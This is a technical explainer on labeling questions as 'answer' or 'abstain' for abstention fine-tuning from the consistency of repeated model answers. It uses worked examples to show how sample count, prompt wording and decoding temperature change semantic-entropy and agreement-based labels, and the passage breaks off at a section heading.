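# Sample count, temperature and compute budget when labeling questions for abstention by answer consistency

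## How repeated answers become "answer" or "abstain" labels

A large language model produces text by predicting one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. When a factual question lies outside what it learned in training, it usually still gives a fluent but invented answer, called a hallucination. One remedy is abstention fine-tuning, in which developers continue the model's training on a list of questions, some paired with an answer to imitate and others with "I don't know". They hope the model will then decline questions it would have got wrong, including ones not on the list.

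Somebody has to decide which questions get which text, and the right decision differs from model to model. Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, checked this with Llama-2-7b-chat. When they trained it on labels made from another model's answers (Mistral-7B-Instruct), the share of test questions that it either answered correctly or rightly declined fell from 74.75% to 69.00%. So developers make the labels from the model's own behaviour. They ask it the same question several times, with some randomness switched on, and look at whether the answers agree. A model that has a fact firmly stored tends to repeat it, while a model that is guessing tends to guess differently each time. (Not always. It can also repeat one wrong guess ten times over.)

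### From a question to a training target

Tjandra, Razzak and colleagues (2024) describe one of the simplest versions of the procedure in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy*. They took 2,000 training questions from each of four question-answering datasets. For each question, they drew one answer from Llama-3-8B-Instruct at a temperature of 0.1, which they call the standard response. Temperature (T) divides the model's logits, its raw scores for each possible next token, before the sampler turns them into probabilities. A low temperature concentrates probability on the most likely tokens, so the model gives nearly the same response on every attempt. At T = 1, the sampler uses the model's probabilities unchanged.

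Tjandra and colleagues then drew ten more answers at T = 1.0. The number of these answers is the sample count, n. The labeling prompt is the set of instructions and examples that surround the question during the draws, and they used two. One has five worked examples and an instruction to answer as briefly as possible. The other has no examples and an instruction to answer in a single complete sentence.

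Next comes grouping, because "Paris" and "He died in Paris" ought to count as one answer. Tjandra and colleagues gave pairs of answers to a second model that judges entailment, meaning whether one statement follows from another. Two answers go into the same group, or cluster, if each entails the other. The entailment model has to see the question too. "Paris" on its own does not entail "The capital of France is Paris", but as replies to a question about the capital of France the two entail each other. The clustering is greedy: take the first answer that has no cluster, open one for it, and add every later answer that means the same. (The Python listing in the paper numbers those later answers from the start of the list instead of from their own positions, so anyone who copies it should correct the index.)

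A formula then reduces the clusters to one score, which the developer compares with a cutoff to label the question "answer" or "abstain". Questions labeled "answer" get the standard response as their training target, and those labeled "abstain" get the sentence "I don't know the answer." The developer uses the ten sampled answers only to compute the score.

*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) had earlier proposed R-Tuning-U, which also scores repeated answers but counts each distinct string separately instead of grouping answers by meaning. This does little harm with multiple-choice letters or answers of one or two words, but it fails badly with full sentences. Ten differently worded sentences that all name Paris count as ten different answers, so the question gets the highest possible uncertainty score.

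String comparison causes the same trouble when researchers check sampled answers against a reference answer. In *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026), researchers at Naver Cloud, Seoul National University and KAIST scored sampled answers from Llama 3.2-3B with several matching methods. On the medical dataset MedQA, exact string matching found no correct answer for 87.98% of questions, compared with 67.34% when a language model judged the answers. On the science questions of SciQ, the figure dropped from 40.00% to 14.38%. A human annotator agreed with the judge model on 93.8% of a sample of MedQA answers and with exact matching on 71.2%, a wide gap, though it comes from one annotator and a small sample. If questions are labeled "abstain" whenever no sampled answer is right, switching from exact matching to the judge model would change the label of about a fifth of the MedQA questions.

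### The scores

Write a₀ for the standard response, a₁ to aₙ for the sampled answers, and C₁ to Cₘ for the clusters they form. The agreement share is the fraction of sampled answers that mean the same as the standard response:

$$\text{agreement share} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}(a_i \equiv a_0)$$

Here the symbol **1** stands for 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 when it does not, and ≡ means "has the same meaning as". The largest-cluster share ignores the standard response and takes the fraction of sampled answers in the biggest cluster:

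$$\text{largest-cluster share} = \max_j \frac{|C_j|}{n}$$

Zhang and colleagues used this quantity, computed on answer strings, as a confidence score at test time. Semantic entropy takes all the clusters into account. It is the entropy of the distribution of answers over meanings, and the discrete version that Tjandra and colleagues computed is

$$SE = -\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{|C_j|}{n}\ln\frac{|C_j|}{n}$$

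With the natural logarithm the unit is the nat. The formula is a plug-in estimate: it puts the observed frequencies in place of the unknown probabilities, and with few samples it tends to come out too low. R-Tuning-U uses the same expression with distinct answer strings in place of clusters. (As Zhang and colleagues print it, the sum runs over all ten draws. Tjandra and colleagues read it as a sum over distinct answers, which is what an entropy requires.)

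One of the questions that Zhang and colleagues reproduce will do for the arithmetic: where did Hippolyte Le Bas die? The reference answer is Paris. Suppose that a model, sampled ten times, gives Paris six times, Lyon twice, Rome once and Marseille once. The largest-cluster share is 6/10 = 0.6. The semantic entropy is

$$-(0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.2\ln 0.2 + 0.1\ln 0.1 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 1.09 \text{ nats}$$

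For comparison, ten identical answers give an entropy of 0, and ten different answers give ln 10, about 2.30. The agreement share is 0.6 if the standard response is Paris and 0.2 if it is Lyon. The low-temperature answer usually belongs to the largest cluster, but it doesn't have to. Low-temperature decoding follows the most likely token at each step, whereas a cluster's probability is the sum over every wording of the same answer. A meaning with many common phrasings can therefore be the most frequent one even if none of its phrasings is the single most likely string.

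Entropy and largest-cluster share can also rank questions differently. Ten answers split 6 and 4 have the same largest-cluster share, 0.6, as ten split 6, 1, 1, 1, 1, but their entropies are 0.67 and 1.23. An entropy threshold of 1.0 therefore labels the first question "answer" and the second "abstain", while any threshold on largest-cluster share gives both the same label. The extra distinction may not be useful, because a model may be no more likely to be right when its answers split between two candidates than when it gives one majority answer and four different alternatives.

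### Labels that need a reference answer and labels that do not

None of the three scores above needs to know that Le Bas died in Paris. Sampled accuracy does. It is the fraction of sampled answers that match the reference answer, a*:

$$\text{sampled accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}(a_i \equiv a^{*})$$

To label the 87,622 questions in the training set of TriviaQA, a trivia dataset, Cheng and colleagues drew ten answers to each from the model and used string search to check every answer for the reference answer. They used one of the model's own correct answers as the training target for each question that counted as known, and a fixed refusal sentence for the rest.

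The two approaches differ when the model consistently makes the same error. If all ten samples give the wrong answer Lyon, the agreement share is 1 and the entropy is 0, so a developer who relies on agreement labels the question "answer" and trains the model to answer Lyon. The sampled accuracy is 0, so Cheng and colleagues' method would train the model to refuse. Without reference answers, a developer can't detect such errors through agreement, even with a better entailment model or a larger n. However, Tjandra and colleagues point out that reference answers are often costly to obtain and sometimes wrong.

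Several pipelines combine accuracy with consistency. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) first splits questions by sampled accuracy. Above the accuracy cutoff, it keeps a set number of questions whose answers are most similar to one another. Below the cutoff, it labels a set number with the least similar answers as refusals. Similarity is the average cosine similarity between numerical representations of the answers, taken over all pairs. The method also excludes questions below the cutoff if accuracy on them rises after a short preliminary round of training, because the model may come to know those answers while it is being taught to refuse them. A question that gets the same wrong answer, "Lyon", ten times is therefore among the last chosen for refusal and may be dropped from the dataset. The paper's reason for discarding so many questions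 is that otherwise questions that look nearly identical to the model end up with opposite labels, which makes it refuse too often.

*Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (An and Xu, 2025) judges each answer separately instead of giving each question a single label. Its method, FiSCoRe, uses reinforcement learning, which trains the model to favor outputs that earn a reward. The model generates ten answers to each question and adds "sure" or "unsure" to each. An answer earns the confidence reward if it says "sure" and its cluster holds at least five of the ten, or if it says "unsure" and its cluster holds fewer. In the Le Bas example, "Paris, sure" and "Lyon, unsure" would both earn it. The method in effect measures an agreement share, with the answer being judged in place of the standard response. An and Xu add a separate reward for matching the reference answer,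 because a model could otherwise earn the full reward by repeating the same wrong answer and marking it "sure".

The training texts also differ. Tjandra and colleagues replace the answer with the refusal. Zhang and colleagues keep the reference answer in every case and append "I am sure" or "I am unsure", so the model still learns the answer to a question labeled uncertain. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* also keeps the answer, but uses a special "I don't know" token after it.

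Labels from agreement and labels from accuracy are similar for the purpose of choosing sampling settings. Both use the same draws under the same prompt and temperature. Agreement share and sampled accuracy are each a count of matches divided by n, but they compare the samples with different answers. A temperature that scatters the model's answers will lower both whenever the standard response is correct. Findings about sampling for one type of label therefore apply to the other, but findings about consistent errors do not.

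### Fixed values and fixed fractions

A developer can set the cutoff at a score or at a rank. Tjandra and colleagues used scores, training a separate model for each of nine semantic-entropy cutoffs from 0.25 to 2.25. With ten samples, the lowest entropy above zero is 0.33, which occurs when one answer differs from the other nine, so the model trained with the 0.25 cutoff learns to abstain on any question without a unanimous result. At 2.25, the model learns to abstain only when all ten answers differ, because the next-highest possible entropy is 2.16.

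With a fixed cutoff, the proportion of refusals in the training data depends on the questions. By default, Cheng and colleagues count a question as known only if all ten answers are correct. By that standard, Llama-2-7b-chat did not know 54.95% of their TriviaQA test questions and 75.35% of those from Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries. In contrast, for R-Tuning-U, Zhang and colleagues rank the questions by entropy and mark the most uncertain half as unsure, regardless of the entropy values.

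If a higher temperature raises every entropy but doesn't change the order of the questions, the half rule keeps the same labels, whereas a fixed threshold would label many more questions uncertain. But the half rule always labels half the questions uncertain, however much the model knows. Suppose a model gives ten identical answers to 70% of the questions. Only 30% have an entropy above zero, so the remaining 20 percentage points must come from the unanimous questions. Which ones are chosen depends on how the software sorts ties, so two in five of the "uncertain" labels would be arbitrary.

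When Tjandra and colleagues compared their method with R-Tuning-U, they replaced its half rule with the same nine fixed cutoffs they used for their own method. The comparison is therefore between two entropies and doesn't test the half rule as Zhang and colleagues proposed it. Tjandra and colleagues chose the cutoff whose trained model did best on held-out questions, using a measure that counts correct and incorrect answers. This choice required reference answers, although the labeling itself did not, so a developer without any would have to set the cutoff on other grounds.

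### Settings in published pipelines

The table lists the six pipelines' settings for sampling the answers used to compute the score. A dash means that the main description of the sampling step gives no prompt.

| Pipeline | n | T | Labeling prompt | When the model should abstain or express doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, R-Tuning-U | 10 | 0.7 | – | Question is in the most uncertain 50% by entropy |
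| Cheng and colleagues | 10 | 1.0, top-p 0.9 | – | Sampled accuracy below 1.0 (default); cutoffs from 0.1 up also tried |
| Tjandra and colleagues | 10 | 1.0 (standard response at 0.1) | Five examples, brief answer; or no examples, one sentence | Semantic entropy above a fixed value, from 0.25 to 2.25 |
| Zhu and colleagues, open-ended questions | 10 | 1.0 | – | Sampled accuracy below a fixed value, then a set number of the least certain |
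| An and Xu, FiSCoRe | 10 | 1.0 | No examples; asks for answer and "sure" or "unsure" | Answer's cluster holds fewer than 5 of 10 |
| *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* | 5 | 0.7 | Three examples, drawn afresh for each sample | Sampled accuracy of 0 |

Some entries are less similar than they look. Top-p sampling at 0.9 restricts each draw to the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities reach 0.9. Cheng and colleagues' T = 1.0 therefore excludes unlikely tokens that T = 1.0 alone would allow, so their answers should vary less. An and Xu draw their ten answers from the model as it changes during training, so the same question can earn different rewards at different points in the run. Before training, they also removed every question with a semantic entropy below 1. Two clusters can give an entropy of at most ln 2, about 0.69, so this filter removes every question on which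 the model's answers all agreed or split into only two clusters.

These rules label the Le Bas question differently, even though the model's moderate knowledge of the fact is the same in each case. The ten answers have an entropy of 1.09, so the question is a refusal at Tjandra and colleagues' four lowest cutoffs and an answer at the other five. Cheng and colleagues' default makes it a refusal because four of the ten answers are wrong. The five-sample pipeline of 2026 would leave out the "I don't know" token if at least one of its five answers was Paris. The R-Tuning-U label depends on the other questions.

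### What each setting controls

Once a developer has fixed the prompt and the temperature, the model has a definite probability of answering "Paris", say 0.6. A different prompt or temperature changes that probability, so even ten thousand answers at T = 1.0 won't reveal the probability at T = 0.7. The sample count doesn't affect the probability, but it determines how far an estimate from n answers is likely to be from the true value. The developer then compares the estimate with a cutoff to label the question "answer" or "abstain". If the true value is near the cutoff, the label can change between runs with the same settings, which is called a label flip.

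Rules that require every answer to be correct, or every answer to be wrong, blur this division, because a developer who doubles n for precision also moves the cutoff. Suppose that the draws are independent and the model answers a question correctly 95% of the time. It will get ten out of ten with probability 0.95¹⁰, about 0.60, and twenty out of twenty with probability 0.36, so "all correct" is stricter with twenty samples than with ten. A rule that refuses only when every answer is wrong becomes more lenient towards answering as n grows, because a model that is right one time in five fails all five attempts with probability 0.33, but all ten with probability 0.11.

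## Choosing the prompt under which answers are sampled

If the developer rewords the instruction, swaps the examples or lets the model reason first, the 0.6 probability of "Paris" in the Le Bas example may become 0.45 or 0.75. A prompt can also change the score without changing the substance of the answers, by making them easier or harder to match with one another. This is less serious because the developer can apply a better matching method to the saved answers. If the answers themselves have changed, the developer has to decide which prompt's answers the labels should describe.

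### Answer length and format

Asking for brief answers mostly makes them easier to compare. String matching doesn't work on full sentences, and their extra claims can also mislead an entailment model. If the question is where someone died, "He died in Paris in 1867" and "He died in Paris in 1870" give the same answer, but neither entails the other, so they are put in separate clusters. Under a short-answer prompt, both would be "Paris". But if the deployed model will write full sentences, a label made from one-word answers doesn't cover extra claims such as the year.

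To find out which effect is responsible, the developer can reduce each sentence to its bare answer and cluster the answers. If the entropy falls to the level found under the brief prompt, the increase came from comparing full sentences. Otherwise, the longer format has probably changed what the model answers.

Examples in the prompt also affect the length of answers. In *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026), five examples with short answers led fine-tuned models to write much shorter outputs, even when asked to tell a story. Base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, often answered and then invented more question-and-answer pairs, so a developer who samples from one should cut each output at the end of the first answer. Length matters even more when the entropy formula weights each cluster by the probability of its answers instead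 of counting them, as in *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026). Each additional token can only lower an answer's probability, so a long wording gets less weight than a short one with the same meaning unless the developer corrects for length.

A prompt that offers a fixed set of options creates a different problem, because guesses can agree by chance. If a model answers a yes-or-no question at random, its largest cluster will have an average share of 0.62 over ten samples, slightly above the Le Bas question's 0.6. Consistent with this, *Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Self-Adaptive Prompting* (2023) found that entropy separated right answers from wrong ones better in arithmetic, where there are many possible answers, than in two reasoning datasets with few. On one of those, StrategyQA, entropy's correlation with correctness for GPT-3 was only 0.04.

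### Which examples the model sees

The same paper compared entropy on reasoning tasks before and after adding worked examples to the prompt. Entropy fell significantly for every task and model, while accuracy rose. If the pattern carries over to trivia, a developer who adds examples and keeps the same entropy cutoff will label more questions "answer".

The choice of examples also matters. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) collected unusually direct evidence of this. They tested which of 81,700 factual questions PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, could already answer. For each type of question, they drew ten random sets of four examples of the same type, so that a question about one person's occupation followed four others about occupations. With each set in the prompt, they took one greedy answer (T = 0, the most likely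 token at every step) and 16 answers at T = 0.5, for a total of 170 answers per question.

On 20,674 questions, about 25%, the greedy answer was correct with some sets of examples in the prompt and wrong with others. Greedy decoding involves no deliberate randomness, so the examples made the difference. Asked for the capital of Toledo District in Belize, the model answered Punta Gorda (correct) with some sets and Belmopan with others. The share of questions affected ranged from 14% for those about the country where something was created to 45% for those about the type of music someone plays.

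Some of those changes may be only in wording, since Gekhman and colleagues used exact matching and "rock" does not match "indie rock". But when they inspected 100 answers that had failed to match, 90 were wrong, so the examples mostly changed the answers themselves.

Gekhman and colleagues also tried fewer than ten sets. The fine-tuned model then got more of the supposedly unknown questions right, which suggests that it already knew some of them before fine-tuning. They call using several prompts crucial. But the comparison doesn't quite isolate the effect of the prompts, because each set produced 17 answers, so using fewer sets also meant having fewer answers. Their rule marks a question unknown only if every answer is wrong, so having fewer answers would by itself add mistaken "unknown" labels.

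### Permission to refuse

If the labeling prompt lets the model decline, "I don't know" becomes one more possible answer and can make the scores misleading. Suppose a model forced to answer gives Paris six times and four different cities once each. When allowed to refuse, it says "I don't know" in place of the four cities. The refusals form a single cluster, so the entropy drops from 1.23 to 0.67 and a cutoff of 1.0 now labels the question "answer", although four refusals in ten are evidence of doubt. If all ten samples are refusals, the entropy is 0. Discarding refusals doesn't help, because the six remaining answers are all Paris and their entropy is also 0.

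Small changes to the prompt can greatly affect how often a model refuses. Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, wrote four prompts that encouraged refusal to different degrees and tested five models with each on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. The mildest prompt had no refusals among its ten examples, while the most cautious had six refusals and a more cautious instruction. On average, the gap between a model's highest and lowest refusal rates was about as large as its mean rate.

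For labeling, it is safer to require an answer. Pan and colleagues' fifth prompt did this with ten answered examples and an instruction never to decline, and they report that most models rarely refused under it. The developer can count any remaining refusals as failures to match the standard response. If nearly every output is a refusal, there is no agreement to measure. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) handled a similar case by recording the spread as undefined instead of zero when a model returned fewer than two valid responses to a survey question, so that refusal would not be mistaken for perfect stability.

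### Reasoning before the answer

Prompting a model to reason before answering changes its answers, sometimes for the better. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5 with and without reasoning on six multiple-choice benchmarks, and reasoning corrected about 2.4 times as many answers as it made wrong. Reasoning made the model only slightly less sensitive to changes in the prompt. Typos, deleted words and stray spaces lowered accuracy by 2.79 percentage points without reasoning and by 2.38 with it.

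A developer who labels questions with reasoning and deploys the model without it will therefore tend to overestimate what the deployed model can answer. Averaging the two conditions does not solve this problem. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) allows averaging only over prompts that measure the same thing, with the task, answer format and reasoning level held constant. By that standard, a developer can average over paraphrases of an instruction or over sets of examples, but has to choose between short and long answers and between reasoning and no reasoning.

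### Why 90% agreement can hide many changed labels

To show that their prompts changed refusals without much changing accuracy, Pan and colleagues compared the prompts in pairs. For each pair, they took the questions that the model had answered under both prompts and counted how often the two answers were both correct or both incorrect. Agreement was over 90%. That suits their purpose, but it is weak evidence that labels would stay the same under a different prompt.

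The count leaves out every question refused under either prompt, and those are likely to be the uncertain ones. It also treats two different wrong answers as agreement, although a labeler is looking for inconsistencies like Lyon under one prompt and Rome under the other. On hard questions, much of the agreement can arise by chance because most answers are wrong. Gemma-3-12B was right on about 6% of the SimpleQA questions it attempted. If its correctness under one prompt were independent of its correctness under another, the two would still agree 0.06² + 0.94² of the time, or 89%.

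Even on easier questions, another difficulty would remain, because Pan and colleagues drew only one answer per question under each prompt, whereas a label depends on a probability. Suppose that a model answers Paris with probability 0.55 under prompt A and 0.45 under prompt B, and that the cutoff is an agreement share of 0.5. The label reverses, even with unlimited samples. Yet single answers drawn under A and B agree on correctness 49.5% of the time, almost as often as two answers both drawn under A (50.5%). If 15% of a dataset consists of such questions and the model is perfectly stable on the rest, overall agreement is about 92% (0.85 + 0.15 × 0.495), even though 15% of the labels have changed.

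### Separating wording from sampling

To know how much prompts matter for labels, a developer needs to know how far the probability itself moves from prompt to prompt. Let pₖ be the probability that a sampled answer matches a fixed standard response under prompt k. Write μ for the average of pₖ over the prompts that the developer might have used, and σ_b for its standard deviation between them. For one answer drawn under a randomly chosen prompt, the law of total variance gives

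$$\mu(1-\mu) = \sigma_b^2 + \mathrm{E}[p_k(1-p_k)]$$

The left side is the total variance of a match, scored 1 or 0. The first term on the right is the variance due to the prompt, and the second is the variance due to random sampling under a given prompt.

In *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, Kunievsky and Evans (2026) add a level to the same split for variation in what the user wants. They reworded prompts by translating them through a chain of languages and back into English. Among the five Llama and Gemma models they tested, the user's intent generally explained a larger share of the variation in the larger models' output. The larger models were also more sensitive to wording, so the check is still worth running on them.

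Published estimates of how much the prompt contributes to the variance in correctness differ widely. Romanou and colleagues altered benchmark questions without changing the correct answers, then split the variance in correctness into a part between questions and a part within each question. The within-question part was about half the total in most open-weight models and more than a quarter in the commercial ones. They call this part an upper bound on the prompt's effect because they ran each version once and could not separate that effect from sampling noise. Many of the alterations were also typos and stray characters that no developer would put in a labeling prompt. Paraphrasing lowered the open-weight models' average accuracy by at most about one point.

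Messing seems to find the opposite, but for mean accuracy, which can hide changes in individual labels. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, four prompt variants produced accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%, and prompt effects made up only 2.7% of the variance of the estimated mean. A prompt that turns 50 right answers wrong and 50 wrong answers right leaves accuracy unchanged but may change a hundred labels. Messing's formula divides the variance due to questions responding differently to a prompt by the number of questions, so this variance nearly vanishes on a large test. It does not average out in a label, which concerns only one question.

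The result also depends on what the researcher measures. According to *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026), the prompt template explained more of the variation in next-token logits than the question did in all models except two small ones. But a template can raise the logit of "The" over that of "Paris" without changing the final answer. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 36% of the variance in the originality of ideas to prompts and 11% to repeated sampling under a fixed model and prompt. For the number of ideas, the figures are 4% and 34%. None of these results is an estimate of σ_b for factual questions, so a developer will have to measure it.

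*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* shows how to measure sampling variation and the effect of wording separately. It ran one prompt with ten random seeds to measure the first, then 30 versions of the prompt at T = 0 to measure the second. For labels, it is better to test wording at the labeling temperature, for example by drawing ten answers under each of five prompts for a few hundred questions. If Paris and Lyon are nearly tied, a slight change in probability reverses the greedy answer, so greedy decoding can make a small shift look like a complete change. It also misses any shift that leaves the most likely answer the same.

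The raw spread of the results will be too large, because each prompt's agreement share contains sampling error. With r answers per prompt, the correction is

$$\hat\sigma_b^2 = s^2 - \text{average of } \frac{\hat p_k(1-\hat p_k)}{r-1}$$

where s² is the observed variance between the prompts' agreement shares and p̂ₖ is the share under prompt k. The estimate for a single question is very noisy and can be negative, so the developer should average it over all the pilot questions.

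### Spreading a fixed number of samples over several prompts

Suppose that the developer can afford n answers per question and divides them equally among m randomly chosen prompts. Each prompt gets n/m answers, so its agreement share has variance

$$\sigma_b^2 + \frac{\mathrm{E}[p_k(1-p_k)]}{n/m}$$

The final estimate is the average of m such shares. If the prompts and draws are independent, its variance is this quantity divided by m. Substituting μ(1−μ) − σ_b² for the expectation gives

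$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{m} + \frac{\mu(1-\mu)-\sigma_b^2}{n}$$

Using more prompts reduces the first term, and sampling more answers in total reduces the second. Messing's formula for benchmarks has the same structure. It divides prompt effects by the number of prompts and the noise of repeated calls by the number of calls.

If a question has a mean agreement of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.15 between prompts, the total variance of one answer is 0.24, with 0.0225 coming from the prompt and 0.2175 from sampling. With ten answers in all, the standard error around the cross-prompt mean is as follows.

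| Prompts | Answers under each | Variance | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.0225 + 0.02175 | 0.210 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.01125 + 0.02175 | 0.182 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.0045 + 0.02175 | 0.162 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.00225 + 0.02175 | 0.155 |

The prompt accounts for only 9% of the variance of a single answer, but for half the error variance of a ten-answer label drawn under one prompt, because repetition averages out the sampling noise but not the prompt's effect. Under one prompt, the standard error cannot fall below 0.15, and it would take 145 answers to match the accuracy of ten answers drawn under ten different prompts. When every answer has its own prompt, σ_b drops out of the formula and only the ordinary binomial error remains. The pipeline in *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* already does this by using fresh examples for every sample.

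When a developer pools answers sampled under several prompts, all the answers need to be compared with the same standard response. That response should come from the prompt that the developer will use in training, because it may become the training target. A developer who scores by entropy also has to reconsider the cutoff, because entropy, unlike the agreement share, does not average across prompts. If the model always answers Paris under half the prompts and always Lyon under the other half, its entropy is 0 under each prompt but 0.69 for the pooled answers.

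Whether that extra entropy should count against the question depends on its cause. *Semantic Reformulation Entropy for Robust Hallucination Detection in QA Tasks* (2025) deliberately adds it by rewording the question, on the grounds that repeated answers to one wording reveal only part of a model's uncertainty. The method discards rewordings that stray too far from the original or barely differ from it. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* (2025) describes having a model write several clarifications of a question. Disagreement between the clarifications counts as ambiguity in the question, and only the entropy left within each one counts as missing knowledge. If rewording changes a question's meaning, it would be wrong to teach the model to answer "I don't know" because of the resulting entropy. Changing the instructions or examples but not the question carries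 less of this risk.

### Labeling for a known prompt or an unknown one

A developer who knows the deployment prompt should sample answers under it, after removing any permission to refuse, because the goal is to estimate the agreement share under that prompt rather than the average over prompts. In the example above, ten answers sampled under the deployment prompt give a typical (root-mean-square) error of 0.147. Ten answers spread over ten other prompts give an error of 0.216, because the agreement share under the deployment prompt may differ considerably from the average.

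Tjandra and colleagues use the same short-answer or full-sentence prompt for sampling and in the training text. This isn't always possible. A base model may need worked examples to produce a usable answer, so Gekhman and colleagues labeled with four examples but fine-tuned with a plain instruction to answer the question.

Labels made under one prompt become less accurate when an operator rewrites that prompt. If the new prompt is effectively a random draw from the same population, the typical error rises from 0.147 to 0.258, and the increase can't be detected from the dataset. Developers of general-purpose models can't know what instructions will surround a question, so they do better to average over prompts, which lowers the typical error to 0.216. That is still a large error for a probability near 0.6, and averaging can also hide differences between prompts. For example, a question with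 an agreement share of 0.9 under half the prompts and 0.3 under the rest has a mean of 0.6. At a cutoff of 0.5 its label is "answer", which is wrong for the prompts where the share is 0.3.

With one answer per prompt, the developer cannot detect such a question, because a single match or mismatch looks the same whether the prompt or chance produced it. Sampling two answers under each of five prompts raises the standard error only from 0.155 to 0.162 and lets the developer estimate σ_b from the whole dataset without a separate pilot.

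## Choosing the decoding temperature

After settling the prompt, the developer chooses a temperature for the sampled answers. The pipelines in the earlier table used 0.7 or 1.0, and that difference alone can change labels.

### One question at four temperatures

If zᵢ is the logit of token i, the sampler picks that token at temperature T with probability

$$p_i(T)=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}=\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

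where pᵢ is the token's probability at T = 1. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 therefore squares every probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. Take a question with three possible one-token answers: Paris (0.7 at T = 1), Lyon (0.2) and Rome (0.1). The squares are 0.49, 0.04 and 0.01, and dividing them by their total, 0.54, gives the first row of the table.

| T | Paris | Lyon | Rome | Entropy (nats) | Chance that ten answers are all Paris |
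|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.35 | 38% |
| 0.7 | 0.81 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.59 | 13% |
| 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 3% |
| 1.5 | 0.59 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.95 | 0.5% |

With an entropy cutoff of 0.5, the question's label is "answer" at T = 0.5 and "abstain" at T = 1. Cheng and colleagues' default rule, which requires ten correct answers out of ten, is just as sensitive to temperature. If Paris is correct, the question passes 38% of the time at T = 0.5 and 3% of the time at T = 1.

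A higher temperature usually means more refusals under an entropy cutoff, but it can mean fewer under the rule in *What Models Know, How Well They Know It*, where a question is labeled for refusal only if every sampled answer is wrong. This is because unlikely correct answers turn up more often at higher temperatures. If the correct answer is Rome, the probability that five samples all miss it falls from 0.91 at T = 0.5 to 0.59 at T = 1 and 0.42 at T = 1.5.

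### Answers of more than one token

The formula applies to tokens, but labels depend on what the answers mean, so lowering the temperature can change the majority answer. Suppose that at T = 1 the model begins its reply with "Lyon" with probability 0.4 and with each of three openings that lead to Paris with probability 0.2. Paris is then the majority answer, at 0.6. At T = 0.5, the squares are 0.16 for Lyon and 0.04 for each Paris opening, so Lyon becomes the majority answer, at 0.57. Applying the formula to the two meanings would have predicted 0.69 for Paris. The entropy over the two meanings also rises slightly, from 0.67 to 0.68, despite the lower temperature. A short-answer prompt makes this less likely, because most answers then have one usual wording.

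Even when every answer has a single wording, the formula fails for complete answers because the sampler rescales the probabilities separately at each token. Suppose the first token is "Saint" with probability 0.6 and "Lyon" with probability 0.4, and "Saint" continues equally often as Saint-Denis and Saint-Cloud. At T = 1, Lyon is the most likely complete answer, with probability 0.4 against 0.3 each for the other two. At T = 0.5, the formula squares and rescales these three probabilities, which gives Lyon 0.47. The sampler produces Lyon with probability only 0.31, because the lower temperature makes "Saint" more likely at the first token and leaves the even split after it unchanged.

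A developer therefore has to draw new answers for each temperature under consideration.

### Too little disagreement and too much

At a low temperature, a wrong answer that the model only moderately favors can look like knowledge. If we swap the cities in the table, Lyon has probability 0.7 and the correct answer, Paris, has 0.2. At T = 0.5, all ten samples are then Lyon 38% of the time, and when they are, an agreement-based label trains the model to answer Lyon. At T = 0.1, the temperature Tjandra and colleagues use for their standard response, all ten samples will almost certainly be Lyon.

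Low temperatures also hide differences between questions. Suppose two questions each have two possible answers, and at T = 1 the model gives the more likely answer with probability 0.9 on the first question and 0.7 on the second. The first question has higher true agreement at every temperature. But at T = 0.3 the probabilities rise to 0.999 and 0.944, and with ten samples per question, both questions get unanimous answers 56% of the time. When that happens, no cutoff can separate them. At T = 1 it happens only 1% of the time.

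A high temperature creates disagreement that has little to do with what the model knows. A language model's vocabulary contains many thousands of tokens, and nearly all of them have a tiny probability at any given step. Suppose that the model gives Paris a probability of 0.99 and spreads the remaining 0.01 evenly over a thousand irrelevant tokens. At T = 1.5, the probability of Paris falls to 0.68, and at T = 2 to 0.24. The model's knowledge is the same throughout, but the irrelevant tokens are so numerous that together they outweigh the answer. (At T = 1, top-p sampling at 0.9, which Cheng and colleagues used, removes them all.)

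*Efficient Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-based Entity Linking in Tabular Data* (2025) found both problems when it varied T from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1. Intermediate temperatures did best, as measured by how much overall accuracy improves when someone corrects the answers marked as most uncertain. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) provides weaker evidence. It describes the same two effects for entropy measured along a chain of reasoning, but its signal was strongest at T = 0.3, the lowest value tested. The accuracy gap between chains with steadily falling entropy and the rest was 23.1 percentage points at 0.3, 16.6 at 0.5, 21.9 at 0.7 and 14.4 at 1.0. With 300 problems, each gap has a standard error of about six points, so the order of the four temperatures could easily be due to chance.

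### When a new cutoff is enough

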